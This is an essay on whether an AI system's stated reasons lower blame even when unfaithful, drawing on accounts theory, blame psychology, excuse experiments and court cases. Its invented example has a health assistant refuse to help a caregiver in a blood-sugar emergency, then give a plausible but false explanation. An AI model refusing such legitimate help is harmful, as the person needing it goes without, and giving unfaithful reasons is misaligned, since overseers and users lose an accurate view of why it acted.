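# When an AI's Stated Reasons Lower Blame, Whether or Not They Are Faithful

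## Accounts, excuses and faithful reasons

When people do something others object to, someone usually asks them why, and the answer affects how much blame they get. Sociologists call this answer an account. AI systems now give accounts too. A chatbot that refuses a request, or a coding program that deletes the wrong files, will give a fluent explanation when asked, but that explanation may have little to do with what led to the decision. Whether such an explanation still lowers blame is an open question. The ideas needed to frame it properly come mostly from older work in sociology, philosophy and psychology.

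In an invented case, a woman is looking after her diabetic father. Late one evening his blood sugar drops. She tells an AI health assistant that he had his shot an hour ago and is shaking, and asks how much juice to give him. The assistant declines to advise. Her father loses consciousness and spends two days in hospital. When she complains, the assistant replies that it had no access to his medical records and that a wrong answer could have hurt him.

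### Excuses and justifications

The standard theory of such replies comes from the sociologists Scott and Lyman. *Accounts* (1968) defines an account as "a statement made by a social actor to explain unanticipated or untoward behavior". People ask for one only when behavior is unexpected. In one of the paper's examples, nobody asks a married couple why they support a home and children.

An account is either an excuse or a justification. In an excuse, the speaker admits that the act was bad but denies full responsibility for it. In a justification, the speaker accepts responsibility but denies that the act was wrong in the circumstances. Scott and Lyman give the example of a soldier who has killed. He justifies the killing if he says that the dead were enemies and deserved it, and excuses it if he says that killing is wrong but he was under orders.

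They took the distinction between justifications and excuses from the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin's 1956 lecture "A Plea for Excuses". Austin's example is a person who drops a tea tray. Explaining that an emotional storm was about to break out is a justification, while explaining that there was a wasp is an excuse. Both explanations fill in more of the story, which is supposed to make the hearer think better of the person.

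Excuses and justifications are harder to tell apart than the tea tray example suggests. The philosopher Marcia Baron, who starts from Austin in *Excuses, Excuses*, notes that it has proved difficult to agree on what the difference is. Scott and Lyman concede in a footnote that "I did it for a friend" can be a justification if the speaker thinks loyalty made the act right, or an excuse if the friend had some hold over him. The health assistant's reply contains one of each. Saying it has no records is an excuse, since it points to something the assistant lacked. Citing the danger of a wrong answer is a justification, since it presents the refusal as the careful thing to do.

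Scott and Lyman listed four types of excuse and six of justification. They had people in mind, but nearly all of the types apply fairly easily to the assistant (its lines below are invented).

| Account | What the speaker claims | The assistant's version |
|---|---|---|
| Excuse: accident | Something beyond my control went wrong | "A server fault cut off my answer." |
| Excuse: defeasibility | I lacked knowledge, or my will was not free | "I had no access to his records." |
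| Excuse: biological drives | My nature made me do it | "Language models are cautious by design." |
| Excuse: scapegoating | Someone else's conduct caused mine | "Your message was unclear." |
| Justification: denial of injury | Nobody came to real harm | "He made a full recovery." |
| Justification: denial of victim | The injured party deserved it | "He had ignored his doctor's advice." |
| Justification: condemnation of condemners | Others do the same or worse and get away with it | "Any other assistant would have refused." |
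| Justification: appeal to loyalties | I owed it to someone | "I have to follow my developer's policy." |
| Justification: sad tale | My past explains what I am now | "My training punished medical advice." |
| Justification: self-fulfilment | The act helped me to grow | (no obvious counterpart) |

Defeasibility, a legal term, is the broadest category of excuse. It includes claims that a person lacked information, was misinformed by others, was coerced, was drunk or did not foresee the result. It is also the natural excuse for software, which often does lack information that a person in the same position would have.

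### What makes an account succeed

To honour an account is to accept it, so that the speaker is blamed less or the questioner drops the matter. According to Scott and Lyman, whether an account is honoured depends on background expectancies, the things that "everybody knows". A gloomy man who says he has family problems will probably not be questioned further, because everybody knows that family problems make people gloomy, but a gloomy millionaire who says he is a failure will only puzzle his listeners.

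An account can fail because the event is too serious for it. People may accept an excuse from someone who accidentally let a pet turtle drown but reject the same excuse if a baby drowned. An account can also fail because the audience doesn't recognise that kind of reason (a drug user's justification may satisfy bohemian friends but not a court), or because nobody can reconcile it with common sense.

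Organisations have a particularly dependable supply of accounts. An official who turns a client away can cite a rule, and the reason at least sounds sensible because everybody knows that officials follow rules. People can bring the same expectation to an AI system that cites its safety guidelines. Scott and Lyman add that a grave enough event will discredit even this account, as in the Nazi war crimes trials.

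Two of the checks people use on excuses seem weaker when the speaker is a machine. The first is how often the same person gives the excuse. Anyone can be late because of traffic once, but a man who blames traffic every week stops being believed. A chatbot may give the same excuse to thousands of users, each of whom hears it for the first time. The second check is demeanour. In Scott and Lyman's example, a mother doubts her daughter's story about a long film because the girl comes home flustered. Voiklis and Malle's *Moral Cognition and its Basis in Social Cognition and Social Regulation* also lists gaze, facial expression and empathy among the cues people use to judge whether a justification is honest, and written text from a machine offers none of these.

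The questioner may even supply the excuse. *Cooperative Accounts* (Poulson, Carter and Crowley, 2017) argues that the two sides often build an account together, and describes game wardens in Virginia who do this as a working method. One warden met a hunter dragging a deer without the legally required tag, and told him that the first thing to remember was to tag the deer. The hunter took the hint and said he had been busy getting the carcass out of the heat and had not thought about the tag until he saw the warden. He got a citation but kept the deer, and the warden later described him as a good guy. A user who asks a chatbot whether it was missing some records is also offering it an excuse.

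### Why truth is not a requirement

This theory doesn't require an honoured account to be true. Scott and Lyman say that the man who mentions family problems may not believe the explanation himself, but he knows that the phrase will stop the questions.

C. Wright Mills had already offered an explanation for this in *Situated Actions and Vocabularies of Motive* (1940). He proposed that sociologists study motives as the words people use to explain their actions, rather than as forces inside a person that cause them. Each type of situation has its own vocabulary of motives that the people in it accept. A stated motive is adequate if it satisfies whoever is asking. That depends on whether it fits the setting, so a false statement can be accepted as easily as a true one.

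Mills thought stated motives affect what people do. People ask themselves in advance what they could say if challenged, and they drop some plans because they can't think of an acceptable answer. He allowed in a footnote that some stated motives are lies, but said this has to be proved in each case. He was studying how motives function socially and set aside whether they were sincere.

Mills doubted that anyone could find a "real" motive behind a person's words, a view that is hard to reconcile with checking a stated reason against the truth. He thought an investigator could only ever find more words, such as what the person was telling himself at the time. This is a serious worry about people, though perhaps an overstated one. It is less of a worry for a computer program, because an investigator can submit the same request again with one detail changed and see whether the decision changes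 too.

### The path model of blame

Mills and Scott and Lyman describe what passes between speaker and hearer. They have much less to say about what goes on in the hearer's head, and for that the most explicit proposal is the path model of blame, which Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014), in *A Theory of Blame*, set out in full. In an earlier chapter Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2012) had called it a "step model", because each judgment builds on the one before:

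1. The observer notices that an event has violated a norm.
2. The observer asks whether some agent caused it. If the answer is no, the observer may be angry or sad but has no target for blame.
3. The observer asks whether the agent acted intentionally.
4. If so, the observer considers the agent's reasons. Good reasons bring blame down to a minimum, and bad ones leave it at the maximum.
5. If not, the observer asks whether the agent should have prevented the event (obligation) and whether the agent could have (capacity).

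A stated reason can affect almost any step in a judgment of blame. Scapegoating addresses cause, and a plea of accident addresses intention. Justifications apply at step 4. Many appeals to defeasibility, in which the speaker says in effect that he could not have known, apply at step 5. The health assistant's reply bears on both the intentional and the unintentional branch. The refusal was deliberate, so far as the word applies to software, and the remark about dangerous advice gives a reason for it. Nobody intended the hospital stay, and the missing records suggest that the assistant had no capacity to prevent it.

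*Moral Judgments* (Malle, 2021) reviews evidence that people reason this way. They tend to look for information in roughly the model's order, and when they learn a new fact they revise their blame within about two and a half seconds. They can blame an agent substantially for an accident if they conclude that the agent could and should have prevented it. Malle also reports that a justified reason softens the judgment, but an unjustified one can make it harsher than giving no reason would. He adds that a justification has to be acceptable to the community to reduce other people's blame, which is close to what Mills said.

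Not everyone accepts this order of steps. The psychologist Mark Alicke has argued that people react to the event first, then read the facts about cause and intention to confirm their reaction. Malle thinks the evidence for this is indirect and fits several models, though he is defending his own. Barbara Spellman, in *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, suggests that the process may run in both directions and repeat, with thoughts about what might have happened feeding back into judgments of cause and blame. If the path model is right, a good reason should lower blame for most hearers. If Alicke is right, the same reason may not lower the furious daughter's blame at all, but may greatly lower that of a manager at the company who was hoping for an excuse.

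The path model also leaves room for a false reason to reduce blame. At step 4, the reason the agent acted on reduces blame, but observers cannot see that reason. They must decide how far to believe the agent's statement. The burden of proof falls largely on the critic. According to *Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped*, communities set standards of evidence for blame and expect the person who blames to point to such evidence. Since a lie also has to be proved, as Mills remarks, a speaker with an acceptable story starts with an advantage.

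### Faithful and plausible

The operative reason for a decision is what in fact led to it, and the stated reason is what the system or person says led to it. A stated reason is faithful if it matches the operative one, and plausible if the people who read it find it convincing. A stated reason can have either property without the other.

Suppose engineers investigate the health assistant's refusal. When they replace "shot" with "injection", the assistant answers the question. When they restore "shot" and attach the father's complete medical records, it refuses again. The assistant refused because of a word it had come to associate with guns, so the reason it gave the daughter was plausible but unfaithful. If it had told her that it refused because her message contained the word "shot", the reason would have been faithful, but she would probably have taken it for a malfunction or a bad joke.

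A stated reason can be unfaithful without being dishonest. A liar knows the operative reason and hides it, but a person can be sincerely wrong about why he did something, and a program may have no access to the causes of its own output. The timing of an explanation doesn't determine whether it is faithful. A post-hoc explanation, one produced after the decision, may happen to be right, and a reasoning trace, the text that a language model writes before its answer, may leave out what drove the answer. Faithfulness also comes in degrees, since a decision can have several causes and a statement may mention only the most respectable of them.

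An unfaithful justification can still contain a good argument. The claim that an assistant without records should not advise on blood sugar may be right, and anyone can assess it without knowing why the system refused. If the claim is true, it bears on whether refusing was the right policy. But it does not show that the assistant refused for that reason, so it gives no grounds to expect a sensible decision next time. Courts face the same problem when they decide whether an official's stated reason was the real one.

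### How much a reason should count

How far, then, ought a stated reason to lower blame? Treated as evidence, it should do so only as far as it is likelier to be given when the excuse is true than when it is false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this exact. Write E for "the act was excusable" and R for "the agent gave this reason". Then

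P(E given R) = P(R given E) × P(E) ÷ [P(R given E) × P(E) + P(R given not-E) × P(not-E)].

In a hypothetical case, before hearing anything, an observer puts the probability that the act was excusable at 0.3. Agents give this reason in 90% of excusable cases and 30% of inexcusable ones. The probability that the act was excusable and the agent gives this reason is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. The probability that it was inexcusable and the agent gives this reason is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so the total probability of hearing the reason is 0.48. Hearing it raises the probability that the act was excusable to 0.27 ÷ 0.48, or about 0.56, so the observer should blame the agent somewhat less.

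If agents also give the reason in 90% of inexcusable cases, the denominator becomes 0.27 + 0.63 = 0.90, and the result is 0.27 ÷ 0.90 = 0.3, the same probability the observer started with. The statement then carries no information about whether the case is excusable, even if it is as well phrased as before.

The same calculation applies when the agent doesn't offer the reason. In the 90/30 case, where 90% of agents with a real excuse would offer it and 30% of those without one would too, silence should lower the probability of a real excuse from 0.3 to about 0.06. In the 90/90 case, both groups are equally likely to offer the reason, so silence changes nothing. A stated reason should therefore lower blame only if failing to give it would have raised blame.

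The 90/90 case is a real concern for language models. Developers train these systems partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people can rate how a reason sounds far more easily than whether it matches the operative reason. A model that always finds the most acceptable reason would give it in excusable and inexcusable cases alike. An observer who assumes something like 90/30, as in ordinary life, will then move to 0.56 when the evidence supports 0.3. The wording of the reason would not reveal this mistake. The observer would need to know how the system behaves across many cases, including ones where the excuse is known to be false.

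### Four claims to test

The hypothesis that an AI's stated reasons lower blame whether or not they are faithful bundles together several claims, which need different kinds of evidence:

1. **Reasons lower blame of machines.** The test is to show people the same harmful act by a machine with and without a reason. The claim could fail because people refuse to treat software as an agent and blame the company instead, or because the reason strikes them as a bad one and makes things worse.
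2. **The effect does not depend on faithfulness.** Here the comparison is between a faithful and an unfaithful reason that are equally plausible. Blame might fall equally because hearers cannot tell the two apart, or because they do not care, and only a study that reveals the operative reason can separate these. Experiments on false excuses between people are the nearest precedent.
3. **AI reasons are often unfaithful.** This is a claim about machines, and no survey of human opinion can settle it. It requires experiments that change the input and check whether the stated reason keeps up with the decision.
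4. **Overseers act on them.** An overseer is a person charged with checking, approving or correcting an AI's decisions. The thing to measure is reliance, meaning how often that person follows the AI's recommendation, right or wrong.

Some of these claims can be true while others are false. If people blame machines just as much after hearing a reason, the first claim is false, but an overseer might still approve a bad recommendation because it came with a persuasive explanation. If AI reasons were mostly faithful, a fall in blame would often be deserved, and there would be little to object to. The third and fourth claims are troubling together, even if hearing a reason doesn't make people blame machines less.

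## False excuses between people

Social psychologists have studied excuses between people for decades, and their experiments show fairly clearly that a good excuse reduces blame. Few of these experiments come close to testing whether an excuse would still reduce blame if listeners knew it was false.

### What people say and what they keep back

The main work on false excuses between people is *An Attributional Analysis of Excuse Giving*, by Weiner, Amirkhan, Folkes and Verette (1987). They asked people to recall times when they had broken a social obligation, such as a date or an appointment, and to report both the reason they gave and any reason they withheld. People had mostly blamed transport trouble, illness or other commitments, and had mostly withheld that they hadn't wanted to go or had forgotten.

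Attribution theory, which deals with how people explain events, offers a reason for the switch. According to Weiner (2018), people distinguish causes by whether they lie inside or outside the person, whether they last, and whether the person could control them. Anger depends on control. If a student fails an exam because she didn't study, other people get angry with her, but if she fails because she lacks aptitude, they feel sorry for her, even though both causes lie within her. People also react more harshly to obesity when they attribute it to overeating than when they attribute it to genes. Weiner adds that people don't usually blame someone for a result she couldn't control. He calls the findings "definitively replicable", and although he is judging his own theory, he can cite scores of studies.

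Someone who forgot a lunch date and blames the bus replaces a controllable cause with an uncontrollable one. If the listener believes the excuse, their anger should turn to sympathy.

Other studies also found a preference for such causes. In *A closer look at explanations in refusals*, 100 Chinese university students wrote down how they would turn people down in various situations, and most of their reasons were things outside their control. In *Excuse giving, social decision making, and Bayesian statistics*, Franco (2017) surveyed 92 undergraduates and found that they preferred external excuses (the bus broke down) to internal ones (I wanted to arrive a little later) only when they badly wanted the other person to excuse them.

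False excuses can be hard to spot because they resemble true ones. Caron, Whitbourne and Halgin (1992) and Roig and Caso (2005) found that the most common false excuses among college students were personal illness, a family emergency and failure to understand the assignment, which were also the most common genuine excuses. A lecturer can therefore infer very little from the type of excuse, and needs a doctor's note or some knowledge of the student to judge whether it is true.

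### The late arrival

Weiner and his colleagues also tested excuses in the laboratory. Two students signed up for the same session, and the experimenters detained one while the other waited. They then told the late student to give a good excuse, a bad excuse, no excuse, or an excuse of their own choosing. The waiting student, who did not know about these instructions, reported their own feelings and rated the late student.

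Students who heard a good excuse were less annoyed than those who heard a bad one or none, thought better of the latecomer, and were more willing to meet again. Latecomers who could choose their excuse tended to pick a good one, and it worked for them too. Giving a reason evidently wasn't enough, since latecomers who admitted to carelessness gained little from explaining.

The experimenters had caused the delay, so a latecomer who blamed the traffic was making it up. To that extent, the experiment shows that false excuses work. But the waiting students had no reason to suspect a lie, and nobody told them the truth and then asked how they felt about the latecomer. The results therefore don't show whether listeners care if an excuse is true, since listeners who care a great deal would react the same way if they were fooled.

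Three decades later, Mroz and Allen (2019), in *To Excuse or Not to Excuse*, also studied lateness, this time at work meetings. They showed people videos of a colleague who arrived late and gave an excuse, apologised or said nothing. An excuse worked better than saying nothing, but the comparisons involving an apology were less clear. Nearly 560 working adults took part in this experiment, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Too Late To Apologize*. In a follow-up survey about real late arrivals, people preferred a colleague who gave both an excuse and an apology to one who gave only an excuse or said nothing. About 70% of those who recalled a late arrival said the person had done both, so the experiment, which tested excuses and apologies separately, may not reflect how people actually behave.

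Mroz and Allen asked about willingness to help the latecomer and expectations of his work, rather than about blame. They suggest that silence does badly because people expect a latecomer to acknowledge being late, so someone who sits down without a word breaks a second rule. Part of an excuse's apparent effect may therefore come from the penalty for saying nothing. An AI system that stays silent might escape that penalty if people don't expect it to explain itself, though these experiments can't establish whether it would.

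### Which accounts people accept

Blumstein and colleagues (1974), in *The Honoring of Accounts*, studied what makes people accept an explanation for a minor offence. The offender's moral worth, signs of penitence, the offender's status relative to the audience and the seriousness of the offence all mattered. Truth isn't on this list, but listeners who can't check an explanation may use some of these factors in its place, such as whether the person giving it seems decent.

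*To Justify or Excuse?* (Shaw, Wild and Colquitt, 2003), a meta-analysis combining 54 independent samples, found that explanations strongly affected how fairly people felt treated and whether they cooperated, retaliated or withdrew. Explanations helped more after bad outcomes than after good ones, and excuses helped more than justifications. Justifications may be harder to accept because the injured person has to agree that the injury was right. The meta-analysis did not measure blame directly, but if the pattern carries over, the health assistant's excuse that it had no records should calm the daughter more than its warning about dangerous advice.

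Excuses don't have this advantage everywhere. *Explanations*, a study of customers after service failures, found that excuses and apologies satisfied people more than justifications did only when the explanation seemed to be of high quality. The researchers measured customers' perceptions, so the explanation didn't have to actually be good.

Denials can lower blame even more. In *Accounts Offered For Unethical Research Practices*, a random sample of psychologists read about a fictitious researcher who had plagiarised a paper or fabricated data, and then read his account. They judged him most favourably when he denied it and least favourably when he tried to justify it. The denial may have made some readers doubt that he did it, in which case they were giving him the benefit of the doubt rather than forgiving someone they knew was lying.

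In *Not so bad after all?*, Korman, Cusimano and colleagues (2014) asked people to recount an offence they had committed, rate their blame for it, explain it, and then rate the blame again. People offered far more belief reasons ("I thought she had finished with it") than desire reasons ("I wanted it"), as one would expect if they sensed that belief reasons sound better. But when initial blame was high, even belief reasons no longer lowered it. Because the offenders rated themselves, the study is better evidence about how people excuse themselves than about what their victims will accept. Still, a reason that doesn't change a serious offender's view of his own act seems unlikely to persuade the person he hurt.

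### The copying machine

*The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) reports an experiment that measured compliance with a request, not blame. People often cite it to show that any reason is enough. An experimenter sat within sight of a copying machine in a university library in New York. When someone was about to use the machine, the experimenter walked over and asked to go first, with either 5 or 20 pages to copy.

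Some of the 120 people heard only the request. Others also heard "because I'm in a rush", and a third group heard "because I have to make copies", which added almost no information at a copying machine. The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more. The share who agreed was as follows.

| | No reason | Empty reason ("I have to make copies") | Real reason ("I'm in a rush") |
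|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% of 15 people | 93% of 15 | 94% of 16 |
| Large favour | 24% of 25 people | 24% of 25 | 42% of 24 |

The empty reason got people to agree to a small favour as often as the real one did, but it had no effect when the favour was large. Langer and colleagues took this to mean that people often follow a script of agreeing to any request that comes with a reason, and that they consider the reason itself only when the favour takes some effort.

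People who retell the story tend to leave out the second row, in which three quarters of those asked for a large favour with an empty reason refused. For example, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2024), in *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who wrote that people accepted almost any statement with the form of an explanation.

The first row isn't very solid either. For small favours, 14 of 15 people agreed when they heard the empty reason, compared with 9 of 15 who heard no reason. One of the two experimenters also knew what the study was meant to show. Gelman calculates that the empty reason raised agreement by 33 percentage points more for small favours than for large ones, with a standard error of 19 points. A standard error measures how far an estimate is likely to stray by chance, and an estimate less than two standard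 errors from zero is weak evidence of a difference.

Valerie Folkes, one of Weiner's co-authors on excuses, tried a partial replication. In *Mindlessness or mindfulness* she reports four studies, three of them at copying machines. In the first, with 82 people, fewer agreed when the experimenter said "because I don't want to wait" than when the experimenter said "because I feel really sick". The next two studies, with 42 and 96 people, failed to reproduce the original result, and fewer people agreed when the reason was within the speaker's control than when the experimenter used Langer's requests. If people responded only to the word "because", the content of the reason shouldn't have mattered. Folkes had changed some of the wording, and Langer and her co-authors replied that people are "sometimes mindful and sometimes not". That position is reasonable, but much weaker than the popular lesson.

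Even if the original result holds, it is poor evidence about false excuses. The empty reason was true, since the experimenter did have pages to copy. If any reason was a lie, it was probably the claim to be in a rush, because the experimenter had been sitting at a table waiting for people to walk up to the machine. The study does suggest that people accept a weak reason when little depends on it, which is the case in many dealings with AI systems but not in a hospital stay.

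### When listeners have grounds for doubt

If listeners didn't care whether an excuse was true, evidence against it would make no difference to them. The social psychologist Barry Schlenker and his colleagues tested something close to this by giving students hypothetical cases, as he described in a radio interview with Arditti and Skirble. In one case, a businessperson misses an important meeting, loses a deal for the company and blames the traffic. Some students learned that a news report had confirmed a traffic jam. Others learned that there had been an accident, but that colleagues in the same building had got to work more or less on time. In a second case, an employee blames the flu for unfinished work, and either many people in the building were struggling with the flu or this employee was almost the only one.

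The excuse was the same in both versions, but students blamed the person much more when the corroboration was poor or missing. They also rated him as deceitful, ineffective and self-absorbed, and wouldn't trust him with an important job. This is the best evidence here that truth matters to listeners. People seem to assume that an excuse is true until something casts doubt on it, and then they hold it against the speaker.

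A weakness of the study is that the excuse may have been true. Even if colleagues got through the same traffic, the businessperson may have been caught in a jam that he could have avoided by leaving earlier, which would also raise blame. The ratings of deceit suggest that students suspected a lie, but they had no proof. A cleaner experiment would reveal that the excuse was false while leaving it just as clear that the speaker could not have prevented the delay.

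In *Acceptance of External Versus Internal Excuses* (1995), people judged a student whose professor had caught him cheating on a test, which left no room for doubt. They thought better of him when he accepted responsibility than when he made an excuse. This fits Malle's finding that a bad reason can bring harsher judgment than no reason.

Listeners can also infer dishonesty from how an explanation sounds, without any evidence about the facts. In *Verbal Accounts And Attributions Of Social Motives*, people played a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player can cooperate or try to gain at the other's expense, against an opponent who was secretly working with the experimenters. The opponent used threats and then explained why. Players who heard that he had wanted to encourage cooperation saw him as cooperative. Those who heard a claim about restoring fairness across different relationships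 apparently found it illegitimate, and saw him as deceitful.

This works against honest people with strange stories. Schlenker remarks that "the dog ate my homework" no longer works because so many people have used it. He would still advise a child to say it if it were true, but he wouldn't expect it to convince the teacher. An AI system that gives a faithful but peculiar reason, such as having reacted to the word "shot", may not be believed either.

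### What keeps human excuses partly honest

Braaten, Cody and DeTienne studied workplaces in *Account Episodes in Organizations* and found that excuses cleared people of blame but damaged their image. For example, a manager may accept an employee's excuse that the trains were late but still give the next big client to someone else.

False excuses may also make the people who give them feel worse. In *Excuse Theory*, Mehlman and Snyder (1985) told people they had failed at a task and let them explain the failure. Making excuses eased their bad feelings if they expected little scrutiny, but left them feeling worse if they believed the audience had access to their private thoughts.

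The effect of these costs on a would-be liar is easy to set out. Suppose a successful false excuse is worth g to the speaker, an exposed one costs L, and the probability of exposure is q. The lie pays on average only if

(1 − q) × g > q × L, which is the same as q < g ÷ (g + L).

If the loss from exposure, L, is nine times the gain from success, the lie has no expected net gain once the chance of exposure reaches 10%. Repeated dealings raise L, because a colleague who catches one lie will discount later excuses, including the true ones. They also give the colleague more chances to catch a lie, whereas a stranger at a copying machine gets only one. If the colleague has an independent 5% chance of seeing through each false excuse, the probability that she catches at least one of twenty is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

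This conclusion comes from reasoning, not from an experiment. Most of the experiments above used strangers or imaginary people, and Mroz and Allen point out that researchers have rarely considered an offender's history. Friends may well be more forgiving than the calculation implies, or may well avoid checking because they would rather not know. The game warden, for example, made little effort to catch the hunter out and even suggested an excuse to him.

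None of these researchers studied machines, so any claim about which checks an AI system lacks is an inference from how the checks work on people. The fear of losing a colleague's respect depends on the speaker having something to lose, and it is unclear what a chatbot would have to lose, although the company that sells it certainly has a reputation. A more practical difference is whether the listener can compare the excuse with other cases. The students in Schlenker's study could doubt the traffic story because they knew how other people in the building had fared. To doubt the health assistant's story in the same way, the daughter would need to know that it had answered other users whose medical records it also lacked. She can't see those conversations, but the company may be able to.

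## A contrived reason before the US Supreme Court

Someone who doubts an excuse usually can't check whether it is the real reason. A court can order the other side to hand over its papers, as a federal judge in New York ordered the US Department of Commerce to do in 2018. The case reached the US Supreme Court as *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). The Court held that a Cabinet secretary's reason for a decision was good enough but didn't seem to be his real one.

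### The census question

The US Constitution requires a census every ten years. In March 2018 Wilbur Ross, the Secretary of Commerce, announced that the 2020 census would ask every household about citizenship, as it had last done in 1950. He said that the Department of Justice wanted the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which bans states from drawing electoral districts that dilute minority votes. Judges in such cases need to know how many citizens of voting age live in an area, and the existing survey data had wide margins of error and was not available for individual census blocks. According to WRAL's *Supreme Court Leaves Citizenship Question on Census in Doubt*, Ross told Congress under oath that he had acted "solely" on the Justice Department's request.

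The Census Bureau had advised against the question. It predicted that response rates among noncitizen households would fall by 5.1%, and thought records from other government agencies would give better data. Several states stood to lose federal money if the census undercounted those households by even 2%. They sued, along with cities and campaign groups.

The government's first bundle of papers supported Ross's account. It contained the Justice Department's December 2017 letter and the Bureau's analyses. Ross then added a memo disclosing that he had been considering the question since early 2017 and had himself asked whether the Justice Department would request it. The challengers objected that the bundle was incomplete, and the two sides agreed to add more than 12,000 pages.

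The fuller record showed that Ross began working on the question about a week after he took office, with no hint that he had voting rights in mind. His director of policy didn't know why Ross wanted the question but saw it as his task to "find the best rationale". The director approached the Department of Homeland Security and an immigration office within the Justice Department, neither of which enforces the Voting Rights Act. When that failed, he asked staff whether Ross could act without a request from anyone. The Justice Department's civil rights lawyers showed interest only after Ross contacted the Attorney General himself. Commerce staff contributed heavily to the letter that followed, and the Justice Department then declined to talk with the Census Bureau about other ways to get the data. Justice Breyer added that the official who wrote the letter had agreed that the question wasn't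 necessary for enforcing the Act.

### Adequate but contrived

Chief Justice Roberts, who wrote the main opinion, found nothing wrong with the reason itself. If the Bureau used other agencies' records alone, it would have to estimate the citizenship of about 35 million people. If it also asked people about their citizenship, it would have to estimate only 13.8 million, though some people would answer falsely. The Bureau could not measure which method's errors were worse, so Roberts concluded that Ross was entitled to choose and that his decision was "reasonable and reasonably explained".

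Roberts also agreed with the government that officials may arrive with a policy in mind and look for legal support afterwards, and that they may have unstated political reasons alongside the stated one. He accepted that judges should not normally look into an official's mind without a "strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior". But Ross had given only one reason, and it seemed to have been contrived. Agencies have to explain themselves so that courts and the public can examine their reasons, and Roberts wrote, "Accepting contrived reasons would defeat the purpose of the enterprise." The U.S. Supreme Court sent the decision back to the department without holding that the question was unlawful. The administration soon gave up, and the 2020 census went ahead without the question.

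Only Roberts agreed with both parts of the ruling. The four other conservative justices thought the reason was adequate and would have ended the review there. The four liberal justices thought it was both inadequate and contrived, and agreed that the contrivance was enough to send the decision back.

Nobody established Ross's real reason. The trial judge found that it had nothing to do with the Voting Rights Act and that the challengers hadn't proved a discriminatory motive. The best evidence against the stated reason is probably the search for other agencies, during which the proposed reason changed but the decision didn't. A department that keeps looking until it finds an acceptable reason will usually find one, so that reason is poor evidence of why it acted.

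### The dissenters' reply

Justice Thomas, joined by Justices Gorsuch and Kavanaugh, objected that the Court had never before struck down an agency's action solely because it doubted the sincerity of an adequate reason. Courts owe the executive a "presumption of regularity", meaning the benefit of the doubt. In his view a reason is a pretext only if it played no part in the decision, and the evidence showed at most that Ross had several reasons. Five other Justice Department lawyers had reviewed the letter, including the head of the voting section. Ross had also changed his plan after hearing from the Bureau, which would be odd if the whole process was a sham. Thomas wrote that a suspicious judge could arrange the evidence on a corkboard to make "an eye-catching conspiracy web".

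He also worried about the consequences, because most important decisions involve outside pressure, reluctant staff and opponents who want to see the agency's documents. His example was the 2015 rules on internet providers, which critics said the regulator had adopted because President Obama told it to. Justice Alito warned that any of about 1,000 trial judges could now order the questioning of Cabinet officers.

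Thomas suggests that the director of policy approached the other agencies because citizenship data would also help with immigration and national security. If Ross shared that view, he had not acted "solely" on a request about voting rights. The worry about consequences is harder to dismiss than Thomas's reading of the facts. It took a trial, thousands of internal documents and the testimony of officials to show that one stated reason was probably false, and even Roberts thought that such a review should be rare.

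### The Chenery rule

The duty to give reasons is much older than the census case. Its classic statement is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). The managers of a utility holding company had bought 12,407 of its preferred shares while the Commission was considering their plans to reorganise the company. The shares would have helped give them more than 10% of the new company's common stock. The Commission found no fraud, but approved the plan only on condition that the managers surrender the shares at cost plus 4% interest. It said it was following court decisions on trustees' duties.

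The justices found that those decisions did not forbid the purchases. The Commission then argued that its long experience of reorganisations justified a strict rule. The Court accepted that the Commission might have been able to adopt such a rule, but would not uphold the order on that ground because the Commission had not relied on it at the time. Under the Chenery rule, courts judge an agency's decision only by the reasons the agency gave when it made the decision.

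Justice Black complained in dissent that this only made the Commission "use more words". He had a point, since the Commission reconsidered and reached the same result for new reasons, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1947. *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* (2007) defends the rule as a way to make accountable officials, not just their lawyers, adopt the grounds for a decision. That is worth something even when the outcome doesn't change, because those officials can then be held to the reason next time.

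However, courts applying the Chenery rule do not test whether an agency's reason is sincere. An agency passes if it gives a false but adequate reason when it acts, but fails if its lawyers supply the true reason only a year later. The census ruling addresses false reasons, though only in an extreme case.

Appeals from lower courts work differently. If a trial judge reaches the right result for the wrong reason, the appeal judges uphold it, since it would be wasteful to send the case back only to get the same result. They can do this because they can work out the correct legal answer themselves. But they can't uphold a result this way if it depends on a fact that only a jury may find, or on a policy choice that Congress has left to an agency.

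### The constable who didn't know

Criminal lawyers have argued for much longer about people who had a good reason available but did not act on it. In the English case of *R v Dadson* (1850), a constable guarding a wood saw a man come out with stolen wood, called on him to stop, and shot him in the leg as he ran away. The law allowed a constable to shoot an escaping felon, but stealing wood was a felony only if the thief had already been convicted of it twice. This thief had been, but Dadson didn't know that, and the judges upheld Dadson's conviction for the shooting.

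*Justification and Excuse in the Criminal Law* (Smith, 1989) explains that the difference between a justification and an excuse no longer matters to the accused, because both lead to an acquittal, although until 1828 a person who had killed with only an excuse still forfeited his goods. Some writers think the difference still matters to other people. They say a bystander may help with justified conduct but not with conduct that is merely excused, and a victim may resist excused conduct but not justified conduct. Smith notes that only some of them also think a justification holds even when the person doesn't know the facts behind it.

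The American scholar Paul Robinson holds that view. He thinks that a justification depends on the deed, so if the law allows escaping felons to be shot, it allowed this shooting, whatever Dadson knew. But Robinson thinks Dadson could still be guilty of an attempt because he believed the shooting was unlawful, rather like someone who takes his own umbrella believing that it belongs to somebody else.

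George Fletcher and John Gardner think that a justification depends on the reason the person acted for. For Fletcher, a justification is a permission to do something the law normally forbids, and people have it only if they act on the facts that support it. For Gardner, there must be a good enough reason for the act, and the person must have acted for that reason. He argues that the reasons against wounding someone remain even when there is a good reason to do it, so a person who does it still has to answer for his own reasoning.

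The two sides are closer on blame than they appear. Robinson mainly asks whether the law should treat an act like this one as desirable, while Fletcher and Gardner ask what to think of the person who did it. When Robinson considers the person, he also looks at what Dadson believed, and would convict him of some offense.

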